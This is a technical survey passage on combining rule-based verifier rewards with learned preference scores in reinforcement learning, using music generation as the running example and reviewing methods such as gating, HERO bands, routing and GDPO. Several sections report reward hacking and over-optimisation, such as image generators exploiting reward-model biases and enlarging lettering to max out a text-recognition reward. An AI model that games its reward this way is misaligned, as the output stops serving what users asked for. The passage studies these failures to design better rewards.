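Suppose a generator makes four clips for a prompt that asks for D major. A verifier gives each clip a verdict $v$, which is 1 if the clip is in D major and 0 if it isn't. A learned model gives each clip a quality score $s$, which is 0 for a typical clip. Clips A (dull) and B (good) are in the right key, while C (excellent) and D (poor) are in the wrong key. The table also uses $q = \sigma(s)$, which under the Bradley–Terry model is the probability that a listener prefers the clip to a typical one.

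| | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict $v$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Learned score $s$ | −1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Sum: $v + s$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | −2 | C, B, A, D |
| Gate: $v(1+q)$ | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | B, A, then C and D tied |
| Bonus: $v$, plus 0.5 if $v=1$ and $s>0$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | B, A, then C and D tied |
| Conjunction: 1 if $v=1$ and $s>0$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B, then the rest tied |
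| Log-sigmoid sum | −1.36 | −0.36 | −3.04 | −5.12 | B, A, C, D |
| Bands of ±0.1 around 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | B, A, C, D |
| Routing, prompt treated as checkable | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A and B tied, then C and D tied |
| Routing, prompt treated as open | −1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | C, B, A, D |

The log-sigmoid row treats a pass as a 95% chance that the clip is in D major and a fail as a 5% chance.

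### Adding the scores

The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

$$R = \lambda v + s$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the rule. With $\lambda = 1$, the clip in the wrong key comes first. After group normalisation, C has an advantage of +1.17 and A has −0.39.

C's quality score is 4 points higher than A's, so A overtakes C only if $\lambda$ is greater than 4. To guarantee that every passing clip scores higher than every failing one, $\lambda$ has to exceed the largest possible gap in quality. Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit, so no fixed weight is always enough. If the designer replaces $s$ with $q$, which stays between 0 and 1, any $\lambda$ of at least 1 is enough. A Lagrange multiplier can instead adjust the weight during training.

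Adding the two rewards nearly always leaves some learning signal, because two clips rarely get the same learned score. But when every clip in a group passes, or every clip fails, the rule term $\lambda v$ is the same for all of them and normalisation removes it, so the learned reward determines the whole update. For example, in *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes training a model to write long research reports, the format reward reached its maximum of 1.0 early in training and added little signal after that.

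The rule term can be an average over several rules. *AutoRule* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether a response satisfies each rule, then adds the fraction satisfied to a reward-model score. With ten rules, breaking one lowers the total reward by only 0.1, which a small increase in the reward-model score can offset.

The same arithmetic applies to penalties. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained models to answer multiple-choice medical questions, using a reward for correct answers and no learned preference score. They subtracted one penalty for stating the answer without reasoning and another for writing too much before the marked reasoning section. Depending on the weights, a penalized correct answer can still score higher than a wrong answer that follows the format.

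*Tulu 3* reports an early test of adding a learned reward to a verifiable one. The team trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, giving 10 points for each correct answer and, in some runs, adding a reward model's score. They tried each version with six KL penalty strengths. The verifiable reward alone did better on GSM8K, while adding the reward model's score made results noisier, especially the average over other benchmarks. The team advises against using the reward model's scores.

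This is weak evidence against combining rewards for music or open-ended writing. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, and a more pleasant explanation earns no credit on the benchmark, so a preference score had little to add and could steer training away from correctness. The reward model was still useful as the starting point for the separate network that predicts expected reward in proximal policy optimisation, and the team got its best results by using it this way.

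### Gates, bonuses and conjunctions

A gate counts quality only after a pass. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of language models, uses this reward when training on instructions that a program can check:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat s) & \text{if the response passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat s$ is the reward-model score after group normalisation. Every passing response earns between 1 and 2 and every failing one earns 0, so a response that breaks the rule always scores lower than one that follows it, whatever their quality. A passing response earns 1.73 if its quality is one standard deviation above the group's average and 1.27 if it is one standard deviation below.

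The sigmoid keeps the quality term positive, so clips in the right key always get a higher reward than clips in the wrong key. If the gate multiplied the verdict by the raw score instead, clip A would get a reward of −1, lower than the 0 for the clips in the wrong key. Training would then reward the model more for breaking the rule than for following it badly.

A gate gives no signal when every rollout fails. If the pass rate is 20% and rollouts are independent, this happens in about 17% of groups of eight. When every rollout passes, the quality term still gives them different rewards, so training can continue after the model has learned the rule.

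A bonus uses less of the learned score. A passing output earns a fixed extra amount $b$ if its quality exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$R = v + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[v = 1 \text{ and } s > \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The order between passing and failing outputs is the same as with a gate, but raising an output's score beyond the threshold earns nothing more. This removes the incentive to push the learned score to extremes, where it may be least reliable. However, the bonus ignores differences between outputs on the same side of the threshold, so a group in which every output passes and none clears the threshold gives no signal. It also magnifies errors close to the threshold, since two nearly identical clips can fall on opposite sides.

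Yoon and colleagues use a bonus in CALIF, their method for training language models on checkable instructions. They don't train a reward model. As a stand-in for quality, they measure how likely the answer is according to the original model when it sees only the request and not the added constraints. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token. For each prompt, the original model writes one answer with the constraints and one without, and the log-probabilities of these answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, mark the ends of the desired range. When $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, the reward is

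$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}} > 0] & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints that the answer meets. Prompts have at most five constraints, so meeting one more is worth at least 0.2, which is more than the bonus. Below $\ell_1$, an answer that meets more constraints therefore always earns more. Above $\ell_1$, even an answer that meets every constraint gets nothing. Yoon and colleagues gave up the ordering there on purpose, because rewarding likelihood without a ceiling led the model to write predictable text such as repeated phrases. Earlier methods for the same problem, including one from the developers of IFBench, supplement the verifier with a preference model or a language-model check of intent.

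A conjunction requires a yes on every test:

$$R = v \cdot \mathbf{1}[s > \tau]$$

Liu and Tang's binary reward already requires an output to satisfy several musical rules at once, and a yes-or-no judgement of quality would be one more condition. Only outputs that follow the rules and are good enough get a reward, so an output that breaks a rule can never score higher than one that follows them all. But clip A, which obeys the rule but isn't good enough, gets the same reward as the two clips in the wrong key, so the model isn't rewarded for learning the rule first.

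Conjunctions also leave the most groups without a signal. If 20% of clips pass the rule and half of those clear the quality threshold, 10% earn a reward, and 43% of groups of eight contain no rewarded clip. Conjunctions are therefore a poor choice early in training, though they match what the user wants more closely than the other schemes do.

### Log-sigmoid sums

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, looked for a way to add learned scores that behaves like a logical "and" without a sharp threshold. They count an output as good on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the output's score on property $i$ and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference output's score. If the judgements on different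 properties are independent for a given output, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The logarithm suits a KL penalty. If the penalty has strength $\gamma$ and the original model is $\pi_0$, the optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u/\gamma}$. When $\gamma = 1$, the factor $e^{u/\gamma}$ is the probability that the output is good on every property, so the optimal policy has the same distribution as the original model's good outputs.

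In one example, the first output has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties. The second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The raw Bradley–Terry scores sum to about 4.39 for both outputs, so a plain sum doesn't favour either. The chance of being good on both properties is 81% for the first output and about 45% for the second, so the log-sigmoid sum favours the first.

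The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an output that is already good. Raising an output's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by about 10 under the raw score but by only 1.01 after the transformation. Group normalisation would undo much of this reduction by magnifying the small differences that remain.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid sum on a small language model trained to be both helpful and harmless. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights and keeping the best. At every strength of KL penalty, the log-sigmoid sum produced more responses that beat the original model's median on both properties. However, applying the log-sigmoid with one fixed reference value for every prompt did worse than using the raw score.

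Both of their rewards came from learned models. To include a program's verdict, a designer could convert it into a probability of compliance, such as the 95% or 5% in the table. A failing clip can then outrank a passing one, but only if its $q$ is more than 19 times as high. If the program never makes mistakes, a fail has probability 0, and its logarithm is minus infinity. No quality score can make up for that, so the log-sigmoid sum ranks passing outputs above failing ones, as a gate does.

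### Separate bands: HERO

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes HERO, a method for training language models on mathematics problems. A rule checks whether each output's final answer matches the reference answer. HERO puts passing and failing outputs into separate reward bands and ranks the outputs within each band using a learned score from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics.

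One reason to combine the two rewards is that each makes a different kind of mistake. Several checkers were tested on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to compare automatically. One rule-based program accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones, since a correct answer can appear in an unexpected format. The reward model, with a cut-off of 1, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

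HERO rescales the learned score $s$ separately among the passing and the failing rollouts for a prompt:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha \cdot \dfrac{s - \min s}{\max s - \min s + \epsilon} & \text{if } v = 0 \\[10pt] (1-\beta) + 2\beta \cdot \dfrac{s - \min s}{\max s - \min s + \epsilon} & \text{if } v = 1 \end{cases}$$

The minimum and maximum are over the rollouts with the same verdict, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Failing rollouts get rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and passing ones get rewards between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. If $\alpha + \beta < 1$, every passing rollout gets a higher reward than every failing one. Tao and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and to 0.1 for the others. A lone passing rollout gets $1-\beta$, the lowest passing reward, because its score is both the minimum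 and the maximum.

Narrow bands keep the influence of the learned score small in a group with both passes and failures. Standard GRPO removes this limit when every rollout in a group has the same verdict, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Even if the rewards run only from −0.05 to 0.05, the advantages are as large as usual, and the reward model alone determines the update. Tao and colleagues want a learning signal in these groups, since the rule alone would provide none.

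HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average over prompts, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min}) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}$$

and the final reward is $w\hat r$. The main text gives $w_{\min} = 0.5$, $w_{\max} = 2$ and $k = 5$, so a prompt with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. The appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6 instead.

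Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel $w$, because $w$ multiplies every reward in the group. The weight can affect training only if the division is left out or if the weight multiplies the advantages after normalisation. Tao and colleagues call this step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that the weight multiplies the advantages, but their formula applies it to the reward.

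They trained two models, each on 2,000 problems that were easy to check, 2,000 that were hard to check, or 1,000 of each. The table gives average scores on four easily checked tests, then on two tests that needed a language model as judge.

| Model and training problems | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
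| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in every row. Qwen3-4B scored 48.2 on the easily checked tests before reinforcement learning. Training on hard-to-check problems lowered that score slightly, to 47.4, with the rule alone and raised it to 56.8 with HERO. HERO did not score highest on every individual test. For example, when OctoThinker trained on easily checked problems, HERO scored lower than the rule alone on one of the two judged tests (28.4 against 31.6) and higher on the other (36.7 against 28.9).

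One set of baseline figures may also contain an error. Qwen3-4B, trained with the reward model alone, has identical scores on all four easily checked tests whether the training problems were hard to check or mixed, which is unlikely for two separate training runs.

Tao and colleagues also compared HERO with plain sums of the two rewards. The table also includes single-reward results for the same model, which trained on easily checked problems. The table's last column appears to cover only HardVerify-Math, the smaller of the two judged tests, because HERO's 73.2 matches its score on that test, not its average of 66.3.

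| Reward | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, rule weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, rule weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, rule weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| HERO without variance weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best sum did about as well as the rule alone, and HERO beat that sum even without variance weighting. The sum with a weight of 0.9 on the rule did worse than the rule alone on the easily checked tests. Tao and colleagues blame noisy learned scores that no longer agree with the rule's verdict, but they don't give the scale of the scores they added. Raw scores that vary by ten points could outweigh a verdict of 0 or 1 even at a weight of 0.1.

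The HERO paper attributes the method's advantage over the rule alone to also learning from groups in which every response gets the same verdict. This can't explain its advantage over sums. In such a group, a sum and a band both reduce to a rescaled learned score, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them identical. With standard GRPO, any benefit of bands over sums has to come from groups that contain both passes and failures.

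Ranking the failing answers helped most. When Tao and colleagues graded only the failing answers and gave all passing ones the same reward, scores rose from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard-to-check ones. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference. HERO scored 62.8 and 71.4 with the larger model, compared with 62.0 and 73.2 with its usual one.

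These results may not carry over to music, because HERO's rule checks correctness, while a tempo or key rule checks a side condition. A mathematics answer that fails the check but has a high learned score may be correct but in an unusual format, or nearly correct. AceMath-7B-RM is good at identifying such answers. Its scores and the rule's results largely estimate the same thing. When Tao and colleagues compared the two during one training step, AceMath-7B-RM gave a randomly chosen passing answer a higher score than a failing one about 79% of the time on average.

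A musicality score is a poor measure of how close a clip is to the requested key. If all the clips in a group are in the wrong key, bands would train the model towards the best-sounding one, such as clip C, and away from D. This improves quality but doesn't bring the clips closer to the requested key. For a side condition, it would make more sense to rank failing clips by partial credit from the verifier, as Liu and Tang do, and to use the learned score only for clips that pass. Tao and colleagues did not test this version.

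### Routing by prompt: HARMO

Routing avoids adding the scores by choosing one reward for each prompt. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, used it in HARMO, a method for training models that answer questions about images:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{rule}} & \text{if the answer is checkable} \\ R_{\text{RM}} & \text{if the question is open-ended} \end{cases}$$

A program checks the answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores answers to open questions. About 76% of the 21,192 training questions were checkable. For the open questions, Gulhane and Indurthi also tried a learned signal that takes less compute, in which a small text model measures how similar the answer is to a reference answer. The table shows scores on three mathematics benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

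| Reward | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.8 | 21.7 | 61.3 |
| Reward model on every question | 41.0 | 22.3 | 63.7 |
| Rule, with text similarity for open questions | 40.3 | 23.9 | 67.4 |
| Rule, with reward model for open questions | 41.9 | 25.9 | 67.4 |

Routing did better than using the reward model everywhere. But the scores in the last row match those Gulhane and Indurthi give elsewhere for a run that also rewarded correct formatting. Without the format reward, routing scored 40.4, 25.5 and 67.2, so it no longer led on MathVerse. Gulhane and Indurthi also didn't report a run trained only on the checkable questions, so it is unclear how much the open questions contributed.

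The full HARMO reward adds two more terms to the routed reward, one for format and one that penalises a wrong answer if it is shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group. Adding the length penalty raised the MathVerse score to 44.5 and the MathVista score to 68.0 but lowered the MATH-Vision score to 24.1.

A router uses only the rule on prompts it treats as checkable, so passing answers always outrank failing ones, whatever their quality. As with the rule alone, groups in which all answers pass or all fail give no signal on these prompts. On open prompts, the router uses only the learned score. It never compares the two rewards within a group, but their scales can still matter between prompts. HARMO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a reward model with a wide range of scores gives open prompts more influence over training.

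Routing suits a mixture of separate tasks better than a single request with two parts. A prompt such as "chillwave, 120 BPM, D major, dreamy" is partly checkable and partly open. The dull clip A ties with B if the router sends the prompt to the rule, and C wins if the router sends it to the learned model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides more finely by breaking each task into criteria. It scores each criterion, merges the scores into a single reward and uses GRPO to train on fully and partly checkable tasks together. When every criterion is checkable, this becomes ordinary training with verifiable rewards. But merging the scores brings back the original problem of how much quality can make up for a broken rule.

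Results also depend on which reward the router selects. *RLAR* (2026) describes a system that builds reward tools, including code-based checks and language-model judges, and selects one to suit each query. Choosing at random from the same tools worsened results on almost all benchmarks.

### Separate training stages in released models

Developers can also apply the two rewards one after the other. *Tulu 3* trained its final models first on pairs of answers that language models had rated, then on verifiable rewards for mathematics and checkable instructions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the second stage raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4. A measure of how often a judge preferred its answers also rose slightly, from 33.5 to 34.5, while the average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The model kept its earlier gains in preference, though the changes in the second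 stage were small.

*Nemotron-Cascade* found a much stronger conflict. Its first stage trained on scores from a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Across three models, this raised scores on ArenaHard, a test of general answer quality, by 18 to 20 points but lowered IFEval scores by 12 to 21 points. The report attributes the drop to an overlap between the training prompts and IFEval's prompts, and to the reward model favouring qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. IFBench scores rose by 1 to 3 points in the same stage, so the decline did not extend to all checkable instructions.

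The next stage trained the models on checkable instructions. In early experiments, using the verifier as the only reward reduced the quality gains from the first stage, since a badly written summary can still meet a word limit. The team found two remedies. For a model that always reasons before answering, they used the gated reward, which includes the quality score. For a model that can answer with or without reasoning, they used the verifier alone but trained only without reasoning, where they thought the model was less likely to write poor answers that pass the check. Both approaches raised scores on IFEval and IFBench but slightly lowered them on ArenaHard. Reversing the two stages gave much worse results for the model with two modes.

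*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reverses the order. It trains on checkable instructions first, always with reasoning and without a reward model. This stage causes some loss of general quality, but later stages, including preference training, recover it and barely affect instruction following.

The two reports may disagree about the order because they used different reward models. The first used a model that returns a single number, and the second used a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its judgement. The generative model may be better at noticing whether an answer follows instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade* had suggested that a stronger generative reward model could reduce the conflict. But the later recipe changed other parts of training too, so the comparison can't show that the reward model made the difference.

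## When the learned reward outweighs the rule

Bhosale and colleagues trained VIBE on a plain sum of rewards, with no gate or band to stop a high score for quality from making up for a broken rule. A clip that breaks the rule therefore beats one that follows it whenever it gains more on the other rewards than it loses on the rule reward.

### The condition for the right order

Let $v$ be the rule score, $s$ the learned score, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ their weights. A clip $P$ that passes the rule gets a higher total than a clip $F$ that fails it only if

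$$\lambda\,(v_P - v_F) > \mu\,(s_F - s_P)$$

With a pass-or-fail rule, $v_P - v_F$ is always 1, so if quality scores are bounded, a large enough $\lambda$ keeps the learned reward from outweighing the rule. With a graded rule, the gap can be arbitrarily small, so no single $\lambda$ is large enough for every pair of outputs.

Suppose a prompt asks for 120 BPM and D major, and the designer adds three scores that each run from 0 to 1.

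| Clip | Tempo | Key | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 2.25 |

If the tempo score is a bell curve with a width of 10 BPM, clip A misses the tempo by about 3 BPM and clip B by about 10. A scores 0.40 higher than B on the two rules combined, but B scores 0.45 higher on quality, so training favours B. Raising the weight of both rules above 1.125 (0.45/0.40) would put A ahead.

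That weight fixes this pair but not others. If the user accepts errors of up to 5 BPM, a clip that misses by 4.9 BPM passes and one that misses by 5.1 fails, but the same bell curve scores them 0.887 and 0.878. The tempo weight would have to exceed about 50 to overcome a quality gap of 0.45, and about 500 if the errors were 4.99 and 5.01 BPM.

Some of these reversals are harmless, since no listener would care about the last pair. Reversals involving key matter more. VIBE's reward can give C major 0.84 when the prompt asks for F major, so at equal weights a quality advantage of just over 0.16 outweighs the penalty for the wrong key.

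A designer can restore the guarantee by adding a fixed bonus for passing that is larger than the widest quality gap, and keeping the graded score as guidance for clips that fail. With several rules, the bonus has to depend on passing all of them. Otherwise, a very good tempo score could help offset a wrong key.

### What group normalisation does to the balance

Normalisation changes how much the rule influences training as a whole, while keeping the order of the clips within a group the same.

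If a share $p$ of the clips in a group pass, the verdicts have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when half the clips pass and 0.33 when one in eight passes. When all or none pass, it is 0, and only the learned score affects the update, whatever the weight of the rule.

Suppose all eight clips in a group are in the wrong key, and the learned model scores four of them 0.51 and the other four 0.50. After normalisation, the first four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if four clips had passed the rule and four had failed.

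Such groups can be the majority. They would be at first if ACE-Step v1 were trained with an exact-match key reward and eight clips per group. Adding a quality score to that reward would then make most updates depend only on the quality score.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves a lower limit on the squared error of an update after this division. The limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so if the rewards for a prompt become ten times closer together and nothing else changes, the limit becomes a hundred times higher.

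*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends skipping prompts whose rewards barely vary, using a reward model that separates outputs better, and adjusting the division. Its own adjustment is to leave the division out, which would make the advantages in the example above only +0.005 and −0.005.

### Normalising each reward separately

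Summing rewards can also hide which ones an output earned. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pass-or-fail rewards and two rollouts per prompt. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns one, normalisation gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second rollout earns both rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that outputs in a group with the same weighted total always get the same advantage, whatever mixture of rewards produced that total.

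The method of Liu, Dong and colleagues, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward before adding it:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the reward of rollout $i$ on objective $k$, and the mean and standard deviation come from that rollout's group. A second normalisation over the whole batch keeps the update size stable. In the two-rollout example, earning both rewards now gives +1.41 instead of +0.71.

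Normalising each reward separately keeps any one of them from dominating just because its values are large. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, uses GDPO for this reason. It notes that in an ordinary sum the component with the most variance can dominate, even when the others have substantial weight.

The method also changes the ordering condition. After normalisation, the gap between a pass and a fail is at least 2. In a group of $G$ clips, two normalised quality scores can differ by at most $\sqrt{2G}$, which is 4 for a group of eight. A rule weight above 2 therefore puts every passing clip in a group of eight ahead of every failing one, even if the raw quality scores have no upper limit. This guarantee holds only for pass-or-fail rules, because a graded rule can still produce arbitrarily small gaps.

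Equal weights give no such guarantee, and GDPO can amplify noise that a plain sum would keep small. Suppose four clips in a group of eight are in the right key, and that among both the in-key and the off-key clips, two score 0.51 for quality and two score 0.49.

| Clip | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|
| Right key, quality 0.51 | +1.02 | +2 |
| Right key, quality 0.49 | +0.98 | 0 |
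| Wrong key, quality 0.51 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Wrong key, quality 0.49 | −1.02 | −2 |

The plain sum clearly separates a clip in the right key from one in the wrong key, but GDPO gives both the same advantage because their quality scores differ by 0.02. When every clip fails the rule, GDPO has the same problem as the plain sum.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes adding a small constant to each standard deviation as a safeguard. This works for a format reward that every rollout passes, because the differences between the rollouts' rewards are exactly zero. It does little for a learned score with a standard deviation of 0.01 unless the constant is about that large.

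### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a language model must choose the right software tool and fill in its parameters. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the call was correct, and the other, 0 or 1, checked its format. The table gives averages over five training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
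| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row is a reason not to simply drop the division. A possible explanation is that the format reward has a much smaller range than the correctness reward. In groups where every call is equally wrong, dividing by the standard deviation scales the format differences up to full size, and the model may learn the format this way. The scaling that amplifies noise in a learned score can therefore also help the model learn from a reliable rule.

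The team then trained models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the maximum length reward within about 100 updates, while its correctness reward fell.

Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better on AIME.

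| Length reward | Method | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Giving the harder objective a larger weight may not be enough to make training prioritize it. In music, the rule may be the harder objective. Even training ACE-Step v1 with a reward for exact key alone raised its accuracy to only 12.6%, and a policy might earn reward more easily by producing cleaner sound.

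With three rewards for computer code, GDPO kept more answers within the length limit than GRPO and produced fewer bugs, but pass rates were about the same. More importantly for mixed rewards, the results don't show how GDPO behaves when one of the rewards is a noisy preference score, because every reward in these experiments came from a program.

### Over-optimising the learned score

A learned score that dominates training can stop tracking the quality it was meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this in a synthetic experiment. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, fitted a proxy reward model to its preferences, and trained a policy to raise the proxy score. They could then compare the proxy score with the gold score.

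With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on such things as the size of the proxy model. The curve rises at first and peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It returns to zero at a distance $e$ times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. By then the policy is no better than when it started, according to the gold model.

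In this experiment, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty can still keep a policy from drifting too far.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, such as DPO, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The same formula fitted the results. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

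Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that training an image generator on the reward model HPSv2 produced oversaturated pictures, while training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. UnifiedReward's scores kept rising as the pictures got worse. The team blames group normalisation for turning the reward model's slight biases into strong training signals when similar images get nearly equal scores.

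Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A preference model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The resulting model scored 5.84 percentage points higher overall on their own benchmark and showed less reward hacking. But the method still normalises the win rates. If eight images are equally good and the preference model picks winners at random, some images will win more often by luck, and normalising will magnify those differences too. So the gain has to come from comparisons being more reliable than separate scores.

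Programmed checks can also fail this way. In tests reported in *GDRO* (2026), an image generator raised its text-recognition reward to the maximum by making the lettering larger and straighter, until the lettering crowded out the rest of the picture.

It is still unclear how much training a learned reward can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiment varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A designer therefore has no established formula for how far a policy can safely move when the reward is learned from 4,000 human comparisons instead of 300,000.

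### Fitting the weights to the desired order

A designer can choose the weights so that the total reward ranks example outputs correctly, instead of guessing them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, for a chatbot that had to refuse some requests and answer others. Their initial reward model, trained only on helpfulness, didn't separate good refusals from judgmental ones, or either from answers with forbidden content.

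They kept this reward model fixed and added a weighted sum of rule scores:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Most of the scores $\phi_i$ are probabilities that a statement about the response, such as "Response contains a short apology", is true. A language model estimates them, so they are learned rewards rather than verifiable ones, but the weighting method would work for either.

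For each prompt, the team generated four responses with a known order of merit. A typical set for a request that the chatbot should refuse contained an ideal refusal, two flawed ones, and an answer with the forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimised the average of

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

over all pairs. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. It is the ordering condition with a safety margin, applied to examples. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes.

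The team could also test the reward before training the chatbot by counting how often it ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. Adding the rule scores greatly reduced these errors. The next table shows how members of the team judged the trained chatbots' answers. The F1 score combines the other two columns.

| Reward in training | No unsafe content | Answered safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
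| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human preference data on safety added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule scores added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule scores gave the best balance, though not the safest model. Mu and colleagues also tried training on the rule scores alone for safety prompts. Without the helpfulness score, the model refused safe requests slightly more often, so that learned score was still somewhat useful.

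For music, a designer could fit the weights on pairs such as a dull clip in the right key and an excellent one in the wrong key. The weights would be reliable only for clips like those in the pairs. If training later produces clips with much higher quality scores, the fitted rule weights may be too small. Over-optimisation makes such clips more likely, so the designer needs to repeat the ordering test on clips from the trained policy.

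### VIBE's five training stages

VIBE generates ten seconds of instrumental music from a silent video and a text instruction. A language model plans the music in short patches, and a diffusion model fills in the sound. Each layer of the diffusion model receives its own mixture of the language model's internal states.

| Stage | Training | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation, music from text | About 1.6 million pairs |
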